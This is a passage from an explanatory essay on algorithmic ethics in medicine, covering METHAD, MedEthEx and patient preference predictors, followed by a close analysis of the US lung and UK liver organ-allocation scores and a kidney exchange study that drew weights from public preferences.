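Deferral also depends on the person who receives the case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) warns of relying too much on imperfect experts, of error rates that differ between groups, and of unclear accountability when a model and a human share a decision. Wang adds that deferring is often impractical when decisions come very fast. The woman's doctors may have hours, but her infection can get worse in that time. If the system hands back her case at night while the obstetrician is operating, the pregnancy continues until someone is free, just as it would if the doctors had decided to wait.

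## Can ethical principles be turned into a program?

A doctor facing a forced choice may want advice from someone who deals with such cases regularly. Large hospitals often have clinical ethicists or an ethics committee, but many small ones do not. Some researchers have tried to provide this advice by programming the principles that ethicists use, while others want to predict what the patient would have chosen.

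### A rule learned from four cases

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) described a prototype called MedEthEx that advised on a single situation, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment the doctor recommends. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but can't force the treatment.

An ethicist scored the doctor's two options, accepting a patient's refusal of treatment or trying again to change his mind, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Only 18 cases were possible, and the researchers trained the program on four of them. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine, and the doctor should accept his decision. In another, the doctor should try again, because a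 patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months after convincing himself that he has no cancer.

The program then searched for a rule that fitted all four verdicts. Under the rule it found, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either allow some harm or give up a large benefit. The doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal, however much harm follows. The researchers had avoided giving each duty a fixed weight because they thought simple weights could not express how the duties interact.

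Any doctor can read that rule and argue with it. But it covers a situation in which ethicists largely agree, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that their method can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree. The prototype never got past testing, according to Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*

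### How METHAD works

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes a much broader attempt, a program called METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor. It recommends for or against a medical intervention in many kinds of cases, including abortion, consent by minors and withdrawal of life support.

The team first had to choose an ethical theory. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether to judge acts by their consequences, by the duties they fulfil or by the character of the person acting, and none of these theories determines what a doctor should do for a particular patient. Approaches designed for the clinic include casuistry, or reasoning from one case to another, and the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress. The team chose the principles for convenience, because they provide the same list of considerations for every type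 of case and so are easier to convert into numbers. Meier and colleagues accept that METHAD is suitable only where people already think the principles give appropriate guidance.

The program covers three of the four principles, leaving out justice. A user describes the patient's current health and likely future without the treatment, then answers questions about each of the three. There are 20 inputs in all.

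| Principle | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| Beneficence | How much the treatment might lengthen life or improve its quality, how likely each gain is, and which of the two matters more to the patient |
| Non-maleficence | How much the treatment might shorten life or reduce its quality, how likely each harm is, and how much risk the patient will accept |
| Respect for autonomy | What the patient wants, whether the patient is an adult and able to decide, how well any advance directive fits the situation, and how well a relative knows the patient's wishes |

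The answers go into a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of nodes joined by arrows. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 arrows. Some nodes hold the user's answers, others stand for the principles, and one holds the recommendation. Each arrow has a weight, positive if an increase in the first node raises the second and negative if it lowers the second. The map is "fuzzy" because a node can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can represent a patient who is partly able to decide.

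At each step, the program updates every node. It multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its arrow, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped curve like the one in logistic regression to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. In an example with invented weights, the autonomy node has an arrow of weight 0.9 from "able to decide" and one of weight 0.6 from "adult". For an adult who is fully able to decide, the sum is 1.5, which the logistic curve turns into 0.82. For an adult who can't decide at all, the sum is 0.6 and the node's value is 0.65. The program repeats this until the values settle. A final recommendation of 0 means strongly against the treatment, 1 means strongly in favour, and the team counted 0.5 or higher as approval.

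The team's ethicists advised on which concepts to include and how to connect them, and a *genetic algorithm* found the weights:

1. The program generates many random sets of weights.
2. It tries each set on the training cases and keeps those whose recommendations are closest to the ethicists' verdicts.
3. It combines the best sets into new ones and sometimes changes a weight at random.
4. It repeats this until the recommendations stop improving.

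The training cases came from seven published collections and numbered only 69, eight of which concerned pregnancy, abortion or the beginning of life. Many of the books suggested solutions, which the team used as labels. Where there was no suggested solution, the team's own ethicists decided what an ethics committee would most likely have recommended. The team also added copies of cases with one detail changed, so that the program could learn which details mattered.

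### A patient refuses life-saving treatment

One of the team's published examples is a competent patient who refuses a treatment that would save their life. The user enters a large and likely gain in life expectancy, small risks, full capacity to decide, and the patient's refusal. In the first few steps, the recommendation to treat rises sharply because the expected benefit is so large. Then the patient's capacity and refusal take effect, and the recommendation falls until METHAD advises against treating.

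This shows only the order in which numbers move through the network, though on a graph it looks like someone changing their mind. The refusal probably has to pass through more nodes than the benefit does.

METHAD initially recommended treatment too strongly for patients such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, with scores 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. Many of the training cases paired a large benefit and few side effects with a verdict in favour of treatment, and the program had not learned that a patient's refusal can outweigh both. The team reduced the error by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive.

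They could make that correction because they already knew the answer, so nobody could correct METHAD in the same way on a case that divides ethicists. The episode also shows a drawback of using weights, which MedEthEx avoided. A competent patient's refusal is supposed to rule out treatment, but in METHAD it is one influence among many, and a large enough benefit might still outweigh it in some new combination of inputs.

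### How often METHAD agreed with the ethicists

The team trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits and training ten models on each. It agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the new cases. On the new cases, its recommendation differed from the ethicists' label by 0.23 on average.

How impressive 75% is depends partly on how often the ethicists favoured treatment, since a program that always gave the more common verdict would agree with them at least half the time. On new cases, METHAD agreed with the ethicists 92% of the time about refusals of treatment, but only 60% about futile treatment and 68% about pregnancy and the beginning of life. The last group had only eight cases, with two or three in each test, so the 68% is very weak evidence of how METHAD would handle a choice between mother and baby.

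A bigger problem for that choice is that METHAD considers one patient at a time. For the woman at 21 weeks, a user could enter the danger from infection and her own wishes, but METHAD has no separate input for the fetus's chance of survival. If the user entered the fetus as the patient instead, ending the pregnancy would count as a treatment that certainly kills the patient. So the user would have to decide whose interests count before METHAD calculated anything.

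### Agreement is not correctness

*How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022), a commentary on METHAD, compares it with software that detects lung cancer. That software can outperform radiologists because it is trained partly on early scans in which radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. METHAD is trained on ethicists' verdicts, and there is no later test to correct them, so at best it can match an ethics committee.

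They also doubt that lessons from easy cases carry over to hard ones. Most people agree that an unconscious adult should have a painful emergency operation that will probably save their life. It doesn't follow that a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. The child's case is hard because nobody knows whether the same trade-off applies.

Meier and colleagues concede much of this. They say they aim to reproduce the advice that ethics committees typically give, and *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) repeats that committee decisions are not morally objective. A program that only matched a committee would still be useful to a hospital without one. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest pooling verdicts from many committees, though this would not remove mistakes that the committees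 share.

They see more promise in METHAD's openness. People often can't say how much each consideration influenced their own moral judgement. If METHAD gives more weight to autonomy than a committee would, the committee can see this and explain why it disagrees. The program could also show that one set of weights favours stopping treatment and another favours continuing. Showing both results would be more honest than giving a single score, and is similar to Wang's proposal for reporting a hard choice.

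This openness has limits, because being able to see a weight doesn't show that it is justified. METHAD takes the factors it considers from the four principles, but its weights come from the labels. Clouser and Gert, whom *AI Ethics beyond Principles* quotes, made a related criticism long before anyone programmed the principles. They argued that the principles are not guides to action and merely name "sometimes superficially related matters for consideration".

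Asking people for the weights directly may not work either. In a 2012 experiment, *The four principles*, participants rated how much different principles mattered in general, and gave non-maleficence about twice the weight of any other. These ratings did not predict their choices in specific scenarios. The scenarios may not have set the principles against each other clearly enough, but people may also have no fixed weights to report. The finding supports the METHAD team's decision to learn from cases, and makes it less likely that one set of weights suits every case.

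Another way to keep a program open to inspection is to write its rules by hand and check them formally. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) do this in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, using fuzzy rules to assess ethical risk and testing them on a medical example. These checks can find gaps and contradictions in the rules, but people still have to judge whether the rules are good.

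### The judgements in the inputs

In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) object that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so two users could describe the same patient differently and get different recommendations. Quality of life is the clearest example. Meier and colleagues themselves point out that people without a disability often underestimate how good life with it is. They let users choose a suitable questionnaire and encourage patients to take part, but this helps only if the patient can answer.

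Coin and Dubljević also complain that METHAD has no neutral midpoint, which they think biases it towards treatment. This seems a minor fault. A score of exactly 0.5 must be rare, and Meier and colleagues want users to look more closely at cases that score near the middle. A more serious complaint is that two of the three encoded principles, beneficence and non-maleficence, concern consequences. Anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect would also notice that METHAD does not ask whether the doctor intends a harm or only foresees it, so it treats craniotomy and the removal of a cancerous womb alike.

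### Why METHAD leaves out justice

Meier and colleagues left justice out of their program because there is no agreed theory of how to share medical resources. Britain's health service, for example, gives great weight to how many years of good-quality life a treatment buys, while the United States has traditionally left more to individuals. Any formula would have built one country's politics into the program. The researchers think fair distribution matters little in most discussions of individual patients, and they leave questions such as cost to the user.

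In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reply that leaving out justice makes such a program unethical, because unequal access to care affects every case that reaches it. They say this omission includes procedural justice, meaning a fair way of reaching decisions. That is partly unfair to the METHAD team, who chose a readable network to make decisions fairer in this sense and insist that people must be able to override it. But the criticism is right about scarce treatment, because METHAD would assess Helen, Ravi and Joan separately and might well recommend the same ventilator for all three.

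A program that does rank patients has to put a number on things METHAD leaves out. *Whom Should Be Saved?*, a 2021 proposal for Covid-19, has doctors score each patient's "social value" between 0 and 1. A nurse who is her family's only earner might get 0.8 and a single nurse 0.5. Coin and Dubljević's alternative to METHAD also includes whether one person is "more worthy of saving" than another. Germany's Constitutional Court held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, so a German hospital could hardly use either score.

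In their reply to the commentaries, summarised on PhilArchive, Meier and colleagues separate criticism of how they built METHAD from the question of whether anyone should use such a system. They don't intend it to run unsupervised in the foreseeable future. They suggest using it to train students or to give patients and relatives informal guidance on cases that would not go to a committee. These uses are sensible for a program that disagreed with the ethicists on a quarter of new cases, but they exclude most forced choices.

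### Predicting what the patient would have chosen

In many countries, when a patient can't make decisions, a relative or other *surrogate* should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, published in September 2026, separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A program could help with the factual question without needing any weights for beneficence or autonomy.

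Surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (June 2026) claims that surrogates do no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with 68% if the choice is between accepting and refusing a treatment. Many surrogates find the responsibility very stressful.

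Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2010. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record their age, education, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then use an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate what that patient would want. Gina Bravo and Louise Bernier, in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics (2026), give an invented example in which 75% of women in their eighties with a university degree would refuse a feeding tube if they had permanently lost the ability to decide and could no longer swallow safely. They reviewed 65 publications on the ethics of such predictors, published up to April 2025, and found that nobody had yet developed one. They favour developing one, as long as it supports human decisions instead of replacing them.

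Critics object that what similar people want is a poor reason for deciding how to treat a particular patient. A patient might not mind doctors inferring her wishes from her religion but resent it if they used her ethnicity. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalised predictor intended to meet this objection. It would be a language model trained further on material by or about the patient, which might include emails, medical records and past treatment choices.

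Starke and Jox were among the critics of this proposal, arguing that a language model could not grasp a patient's personal reasons. They later helped build a prototype using somewhat different methods. Earp and colleagues report that it had an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, which is about the same as a relative's. The difference is less than three percentage points and comes from separate studies, so it doesn't show that the prototype is better.

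A prediction could still be useful alongside a relative's opinion. Suppose the model is right 70.6% of the time, the relative is right 68% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree in about 57% of cases, and when they agreed they would be right about 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the model would be right only 53% of the time. In practice, both would probably get the same unusual wishes wrong, so their agreement would be less reliable than this.

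Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor adds nothing of value. If the patient once wrote about what she would want, people can read her words, with more context than the model preserves. If she didn't, the model may produce a convincing answer based on what other people want. The second point is strong, and is a good reason to make any system show its evidence. The first is weaker in an emergency, when nobody has time to read ten years of emails, although a search tool that found the relevant message might be enough.

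Nobody can fully check these predictions. An unconscious patient can't confirm them, many such patients die, and those who recover may have changed their minds. Researchers therefore ask healthy people about imaginary situations and test whether a relative or a program can guess the answers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. In one study that Bravo and Bernier cite, only 22% of terminally ill patients wanted decisions based purely on their predicted wishes, known as substituted judgement, and most preferred to combine their own wishes with the views of their family and doctor.

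### Resuscitation decisions

When a patient's heart stops, staff have minutes at most to find out whether the patient wanted resuscitation. In *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation* (2022), Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues interviewed staff at a university hospital about how they decide whether to resuscitate. The interviewees often knew too little about what patients wanted, worked under time pressure, and saw personal bias affect care. Many were open to help from AI.

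The researchers propose a system to support decisions about a patient's resuscitation status, and list conditions that developers should meet first. According to Benzinger and colleagues, the system would predict a patient's wishes by comparing the patient's data with that of other patients. When they reviewed the field, the system was still only an idea, as were all the other tools they listed except METHAD. They also quote a warning that an algorithm that performs well overall can be unreliable for an individual.

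That warning is especially important here because the two mistakes have such different consequences. If staff resuscitate someone who didn't want it, the patient may suffer, but doctors can usually withdraw treatment later. If they wrongly withhold resuscitation, the patient dies. A hospital can't tell from an accuracy of 70% how many errors are of each kind. It would need to know that before using the system, and would have to decide how certain a prediction must be before staff act on it. The safest time to use a prediction is probably well before an emergency, as a prompt to ask the patient what they want.

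### When a pregnant woman cannot speak for herself

If a pregnant woman should make the decision herself, then once she is unconscious, the best substitute is the decision she would have made. That information was missing in the case of Adriana Smith, whose hospital kept her body on life support for months for the sake of the fetus. Her family could have said what they thought she wanted, and a predictor could have added evidence, but the hospital believed the law did not allow it to consider either.

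A predictor could also estimate how much risk a woman would have accepted for a given chance of a living baby, a value judgement that records of past outcomes don't contain. And it could be a check on relatives with their own interests, such as the families in Vietnam who pressed for the fetus to come first.

Existing proposals suit this purpose poorly, though. Researchers have mostly had older patients in mind, and answers to a survey about feeding tubes are little help in predicting what a woman would risk for a baby. Two women of the same age, education and religion may choose differently because one has had two miscarriages and the other has three children at home. A woman's wishes may also change as the pregnancy advances. A useful predictor would need answers from pregnant women about what they would choose at different stages of pregnancy and with different chances of survival.

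Pregnancy often gives doctors time to ask a woman what she wants, which is better than predicting it. They can discuss these choices with a woman who has pulmonary hypertension months before her heart fails, or with a woman who is still well after her membranes have ruptured. Long before she lost the ability to speak, the Dutch patient with a brain tumour had said that she wanted to continue her pregnancy. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for someone to correct while she still can. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, published in March 2026, also considers digital tools that help people make their own choices in advance. A draft that the woman has read and changed is much better evidence of her wishes than a guess made after she loses consciousness.

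### When two patients compete

Predicting wishes does not help doctors choose between patients who want the same thing. Helen, Ravi and Joan would presumably all want the ventilator, so a perfect predictor would give the same answer for each. It might also predict that Helen, at 70, would have given up her place to someone younger. But if doctors acted on that, they would let her die because of an offer she never made.

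Neither of the conjoined twins had ever been able to form a preference about treatment, so there was nothing to predict. The same is true of a fetus. Predicting what it would say as an adult means assuming that it survives, which is the outcome doctors are trying to decide on. Nearly all such adults would presumably be glad that doctors had saved them.

Predicting a woman's wishes settles the choice between her and the fetus only for people who already believe that her wishes should decide it. McCarthy thinks that doctors may not end a pregnancy before viability even to save the woman's life, so a prediction that was certain to be right would not change his mind.

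## What happens when a formula ranks patients for organs?

METHAD's designers could leave justice to the user because their program looked at one patient at a time. Transplant services can't do that, because a lung or liver given to one patient can't go to anyone else on the waiting list. They have ranked real patients with published formulas for years, so we can see how such formulas work in practice.

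### The American lung score

Until March 2023, American rules sorted lung patients into groups by blood type and distance from the donor, then ranked the patients in each group by a medical score. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for sharing organs, then replaced the groups with a single score out of 100. When lungs become available, a computer scores every medically suitable patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the maximum points for each component before and after a change that took effect on 7 May 2026.

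| What earns points | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| A blood type that fewer donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| A height that rules out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
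| Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| A hospital close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

These maximums are the score's value weights. According to the *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, the patient gets a rating between 0 and 100% for each component, and the computer multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results.

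Two of the ratings depend on forecasts. One statistical model predicts how many of the first 1,826 days (five years) after a transplant the patient will live, and the rating is that number divided by 1,826. Another predicts *d*, the number of days the patient will live over the next year without a transplant. The urgency rating is

(25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24.

A patient with a forecast of 200 days gets 14%, and one with a forecast of 100 days gets 39%. OPTN chose a curve so that differences in forecast would count for more among patients closest to death.

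Joining the list before the age of 18 earns a patient as many points as four extra years of predicted survival after the transplant, or as being predicted to live 24 days rather than a full year without one. A patient who joins a week after turning 18 gets none of those points.

Two hypothetical adults, Leila and Owen, could both use the same lungs. Without a transplant, Leila is expected to live 100 days of the next year and Owen 200. With one, each would live about 70% of the following five years. Leila's hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor, and Owen's is 40. They are alike in every other respect, so they get equal points for everything else.

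| | Leila, distance weight 10 | Owen, distance weight 10 | Leila, distance weight 15 | Owen, distance weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.74 | 3.42 | 9.20 | 3.23 |
| Survival after transplant | 17.50 | 17.50 | 16.53 | 16.53 |
| Distance | 4.50 | 9.84 | 6.75 | 14.76 |
| Total | 31.74 | 30.76 | 32.48 | 34.52 |

Leila gets the first offer if the distance weight is 10, but Owen gets it if the weight is 15, even though nothing about either patient has changed.

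The table uses the current distance ratings throughout, so only the weights differ. In May 2026 OPTN also changed the ratings, so the weights alone understate how much more distance now matters. A hospital 800 miles away used to get about 77% of the distance points and now gets 45%. With the old ratings, Leila would have stayed ahead of Owen even at a weight of 15.

### Choosing the weights, and changing them

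OPTN drew on people's choices, rather than an ethical theory, to set its weights. Valapour and colleagues describe several rounds of revealed-preference analysis, which infers how much each consideration matters from the choices people make instead of asking them for a number. The analysis gave 15% to blood type, antibodies and height combined, and 20% to the category for children and previous organ donors. The final policy raised that category to 25%.

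OPTN's lung committee wanted more evidence about how to weigh urgency, survival and distance. Valapour's team simulated six versions of the score on patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. According to Physician's Weekly, simulated deaths on the list were 36 to 47% lower than under the system then in use. They fell most when distance had a low weight.

The simulations missed at least one problem. Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, but patients with any blood type can use those lungs. The new score dropped an earlier priority for exact blood type matches, and transplants for type O patients soon fell. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, describes this in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* and says the modelling gave too little weight to the loss of that priority. OPTN adjusted the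 blood type points in September 2023, and Sinha says the transplant rate for type O patients then improved.

In October 2025 HRSA also reported that more lungs had been going to patients out of order since the score began. Local organ recovery organisations are supposed to work down the ranked list, but they were sometimes skipping people. The skipping made it harder to tell whether the score was treating type O patients fairly. OPTN's Board wanted to simplify the process by shortening journeys and reducing the number of different hospitals near the top of each list. On 20 November 2025 it used an emergency procedure to raise the distance weight from 10 to 15 and shrink all the other weights in proportion.

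According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, which campaigns for patients, the lung committee had unanimously opposed this because it feared more deaths among the most urgent patients. Two directors of a Florida transplant programme objected that older patients with scarred lungs already lose points because of their shorter predicted survival, and may need lungs from far away. An anonymous transplant physician said public scrutiny had already brought out-of-order offers down to their earlier level.

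The Board was dealing with a real problem, since a high place on the list does little for patients whom coordinators skip. But the simulations suggested that a higher distance weight would lead to more deaths, and the Board did not invite public comment until after it had voted. The emergency procedure is also hard to justify for a change that took almost six months to come into force. OPTN plans to analyse the months between August 2025 and May 2026 separately, which should help show whether scrutiny alone was enough. Public comment closed on 3 July 2026, and the change expires after twelve months unless the Board makes it permanent.

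### The British liver score

The UK's liver score ranks patients by how much longer they are likely to live with a transplant than without one. It has no separate weights for childhood or distance. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the system before 2018, when livers went to hospitals by region and each hospital chose among its own patients by need. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body in charge, then introduced a national ranking.

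Planners at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) looked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. They chose *transplant benefit*, which NHSBT defines as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient.

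The limit of five years has a large effect, as two more invented patients show.

| | Clara, aged 30 | Frank, aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without one | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Benefit within five years | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Benefit over a whole lifetime | 29 | 11.5 |

Frank gets the liver, although Clara would gain more than twice as many years of life. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this is a general pattern. Most patients would live about four and a half of the five years after a transplant, so the first half of the calculation differs little between them. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant, and younger patients tend to survive longer without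 one.

A patient group had pointed this out in 2015, three years before the score came into use. It said the limit undervalued the benefit to younger patients, who "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. When she asked how it worked, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

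Waiting times support a milder version of that complaint. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60. The gap later grew to 156 days. In BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, NHSBT responded that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives.

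NHSBT also rejected the claim that young adults could not get a liver through the score. Over three years, it said, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received one that way and another 285 by other routes. The most urgent patients get livers first, outside the score, and some livers go to a local hospital, which picks the recipient. These figures disprove the specialist's statement as the newspaper printed it, but judging whether the score treats young adults fairly would also require knowing how many were waiting and how many older patients received livers through it.

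### A bad forecast and a disputed value

The liver score's second fault was that it predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to results of this kind in a letter to the Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer from different data sources, and the people in one source may have been healthier in other ways. Because the cancer patients seemed to be in less danger, they rarely received a liver under the score in its first three years.

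One way to tell whether a complaint is about a bad forecast or a disputed value is to ask whether perfect forecasts would remove it. They would remove the complaint about how the score treated cancer patients. No one wanted it to treat cancer as protective, and people with very different views about fairness could agree that this was wrong.

Clara would rank below Frank even if the model were exactly right that she would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant. Her complaint is that the score ignores everything after the fifth year. The developers chose five years because those data were readily available, so an important value judgement seems to have entered the formula for a practical reason.

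Whether the limit is a mistake depends on what the score is for. NHSBT says on its National Liver Offering Scheme page that it expects the scheme to increase the years of life gained from transplants and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. These aims can conflict. Ignoring later years makes little sense if the goal is to gain as many years as possible, but it is easier to defend if the goal is to rescue whoever will die soonest. After 2018, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients, but death rates on the list evened out across age groups and short-term deaths fell. People who think everyone on the list should face the same risk of dying could call that an improvement.

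Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system has saved more lives than the old one. Because predicted survival after a transplant contributes so little to the ranking, they suspect the system saves more lives because it measures need better or shares livers nationally. They suggest collecting longer-term data, or adjusting the formula until the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. Longer-term data would help younger patients only if NHSBT decided to count the later years, and counting them would push older patients down the list.

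NHSBT updated the survival estimates on 4 October 2022 to deal with the cancer problem, but so far it has kept the five-year limit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy that took effect in October 2025, lists changes to how many livers a hospital may accept at once and which livers surgeons should consider dividing between two patients. It lists no changes to the score.

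### Asking the public who should get a kidney

If experts disagree about values, one response is to ask the public. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). Kidney exchanges help patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Two such patients may be able to swap donors, and longer chains are also possible. A computer searches for the combination that gives kidneys to the most patients.

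Often several combinations of swaps are equally large. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two patients have type B and donors with type A. Only one of the two type B patients can swap with the type A patient. An ordinary program picks one based on how its search happens to run, not for any moral reason.

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online workers to name four characteristics that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should ignore. The workers listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had given it as an example. They listed behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, 53 times to consider and 5 times to ignore, and other health problems 44 times to consider and 9 times to ignore.

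The researchers combined these three characteristics to create eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 workers chose between every possible pair. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 6.4%. Heavy drinking counted against patients more than cancer did.

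A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into weights. It gives each patient *i* a score *p*ᵢ such that

probability that people choose *i* over *j* = *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

The top patient had a score of 1. A patient who differed only in having had cancer scored 0.236, so the model predicts that 1/1.236, or about 81%, of people would choose the first over the second. The scores reflect how many people agree, not how strongly they feel, so a score about four times as high doesn't mean that people thought saving the first patient was four times as important. If all 289 people had preferred one patient only slightly, the gap between the scores would still have been enormous.

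The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties:

1. The program finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney.
2. It searches again among combinations that help at least that many.
3. From these, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

However high a patient's score, the program would never save that one person instead of two others.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary program matched about 62% of patients in each of the eight types. The new program matched about the same share overall but matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient, because the other pairs usually found a match anyway.

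When the researchers replaced the weights with almost equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the results barely changed. The public would therefore have to agree only on an order, which is easier than agreeing on numbers. But even tiny differences in weight could greatly reduce a 70-year-old's chance of getting a kidney.

Even if a representative public agreed, its preferences might be unjust. In Discover's *The Ethics Equation* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt makes this objection to a survey about whom self-driving cars should spare. He says that "ethics is not just whatever the majority thinks is right" and that a moral view needs reasons. The kidney survey recorded which patient people chose but not why. They may have passed over heavy drinkers to punish them, or because they expected the new kidney to fail sooner, an expectation a doctor could have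 confirmed or corrected.

Freedman and colleagues hoped to keep out prejudice by using only characteristics that people considered relevant, and most people did not think race was. But this filter was a majority vote, and having a criminal record passed it, with nine people in favor of counting it and four against. The researchers still left criminal records out because too few people had mentioned them.

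Somebody has to choose the weights, and the public arguably has at least as good a claim to do so as the committees that now set them. That is a reason to consult people about a service they pay for and may need, but a weaker reason to let their answers decide, particularly when there is a fair alternative. Allocating ventilators by lottery leads to more deaths, but in the kidney simulations, treating every patient alike produced about as many transplants as following the survey. A kidney lottery would lose only whatever extra years of life or other benefits come from favouring the preferred patients.

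The researchers call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights. They say a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

### What publishing the formulas achieved

Because the formulas were public, people outside the transplant services could find and test their faults. Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the Lancet letter, and his team built a web app that calculates the liver score, and Meredith used it to see how her age affected her result. Patients and doctors can change one detail and see how the score changes without understanding the statistics. Reading the formula would probably not have exposed the cancer problem, because neither model looks wrong until someone enters the same patient's details into both.

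Publishing the numbers also lets people argue about values more precisely. Sinha wants the old lung weights back, but suggests that if distance must count for 15 points, the extra five should come from children's points alone. He says that even with 15 points instead of 20, children would keep a lead that no adult could overcome, however ill. Anyone can check this claim against the formula. It may hold in most real cases, but exceptions are possible. With the other weights as they were before May 2026, an adult with a forecast of 40 days would earn about 17 points for urgency, enough to overtake a teenager in no immediate danger if they were otherwise alike.

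NHSBT heard the objection to the five-year limit in 2015 but kept the limit in both the 2018 and 2022 versions. The score was published, but patients did not necessarily know about it. Meredith's own liver doctors knew little about it, and she found that they could not override it and that she had no way to appeal. NHSBT's policy mentions arrangements for exceptional cases, but these are little use to a patient who never hears of them. In the United States, hospitals can ask a review board for an exception to the lung score.

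### From the waiting list to the bedside

Organ allocation suits a formula better than most forced choices do. Transplant services face the same kind of choice repeatedly, so they can debate the formula's weights in advance, test them in simulations and track the results. A patient who misses one liver also stays on the list and may get the next, whereas a patient who doesn't get a ventilator may have only hours to live.

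Pregnancy also differs from organ allocation because the choice at 21 weeks is about what happens inside the woman's body, whereas Frank's transplant does nothing to Clara's. A transplant service has to apply the same weights to everyone, because it would be unfair to let each patient decide how much their own age or distance should count. The pregnant woman is not competing with strangers, so that reason for a shared rule does not apply to her. If she is able to decide, a nationally agreed ratio between the two lives would replace her judgement with other people's.

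## How do language models choose when they must?

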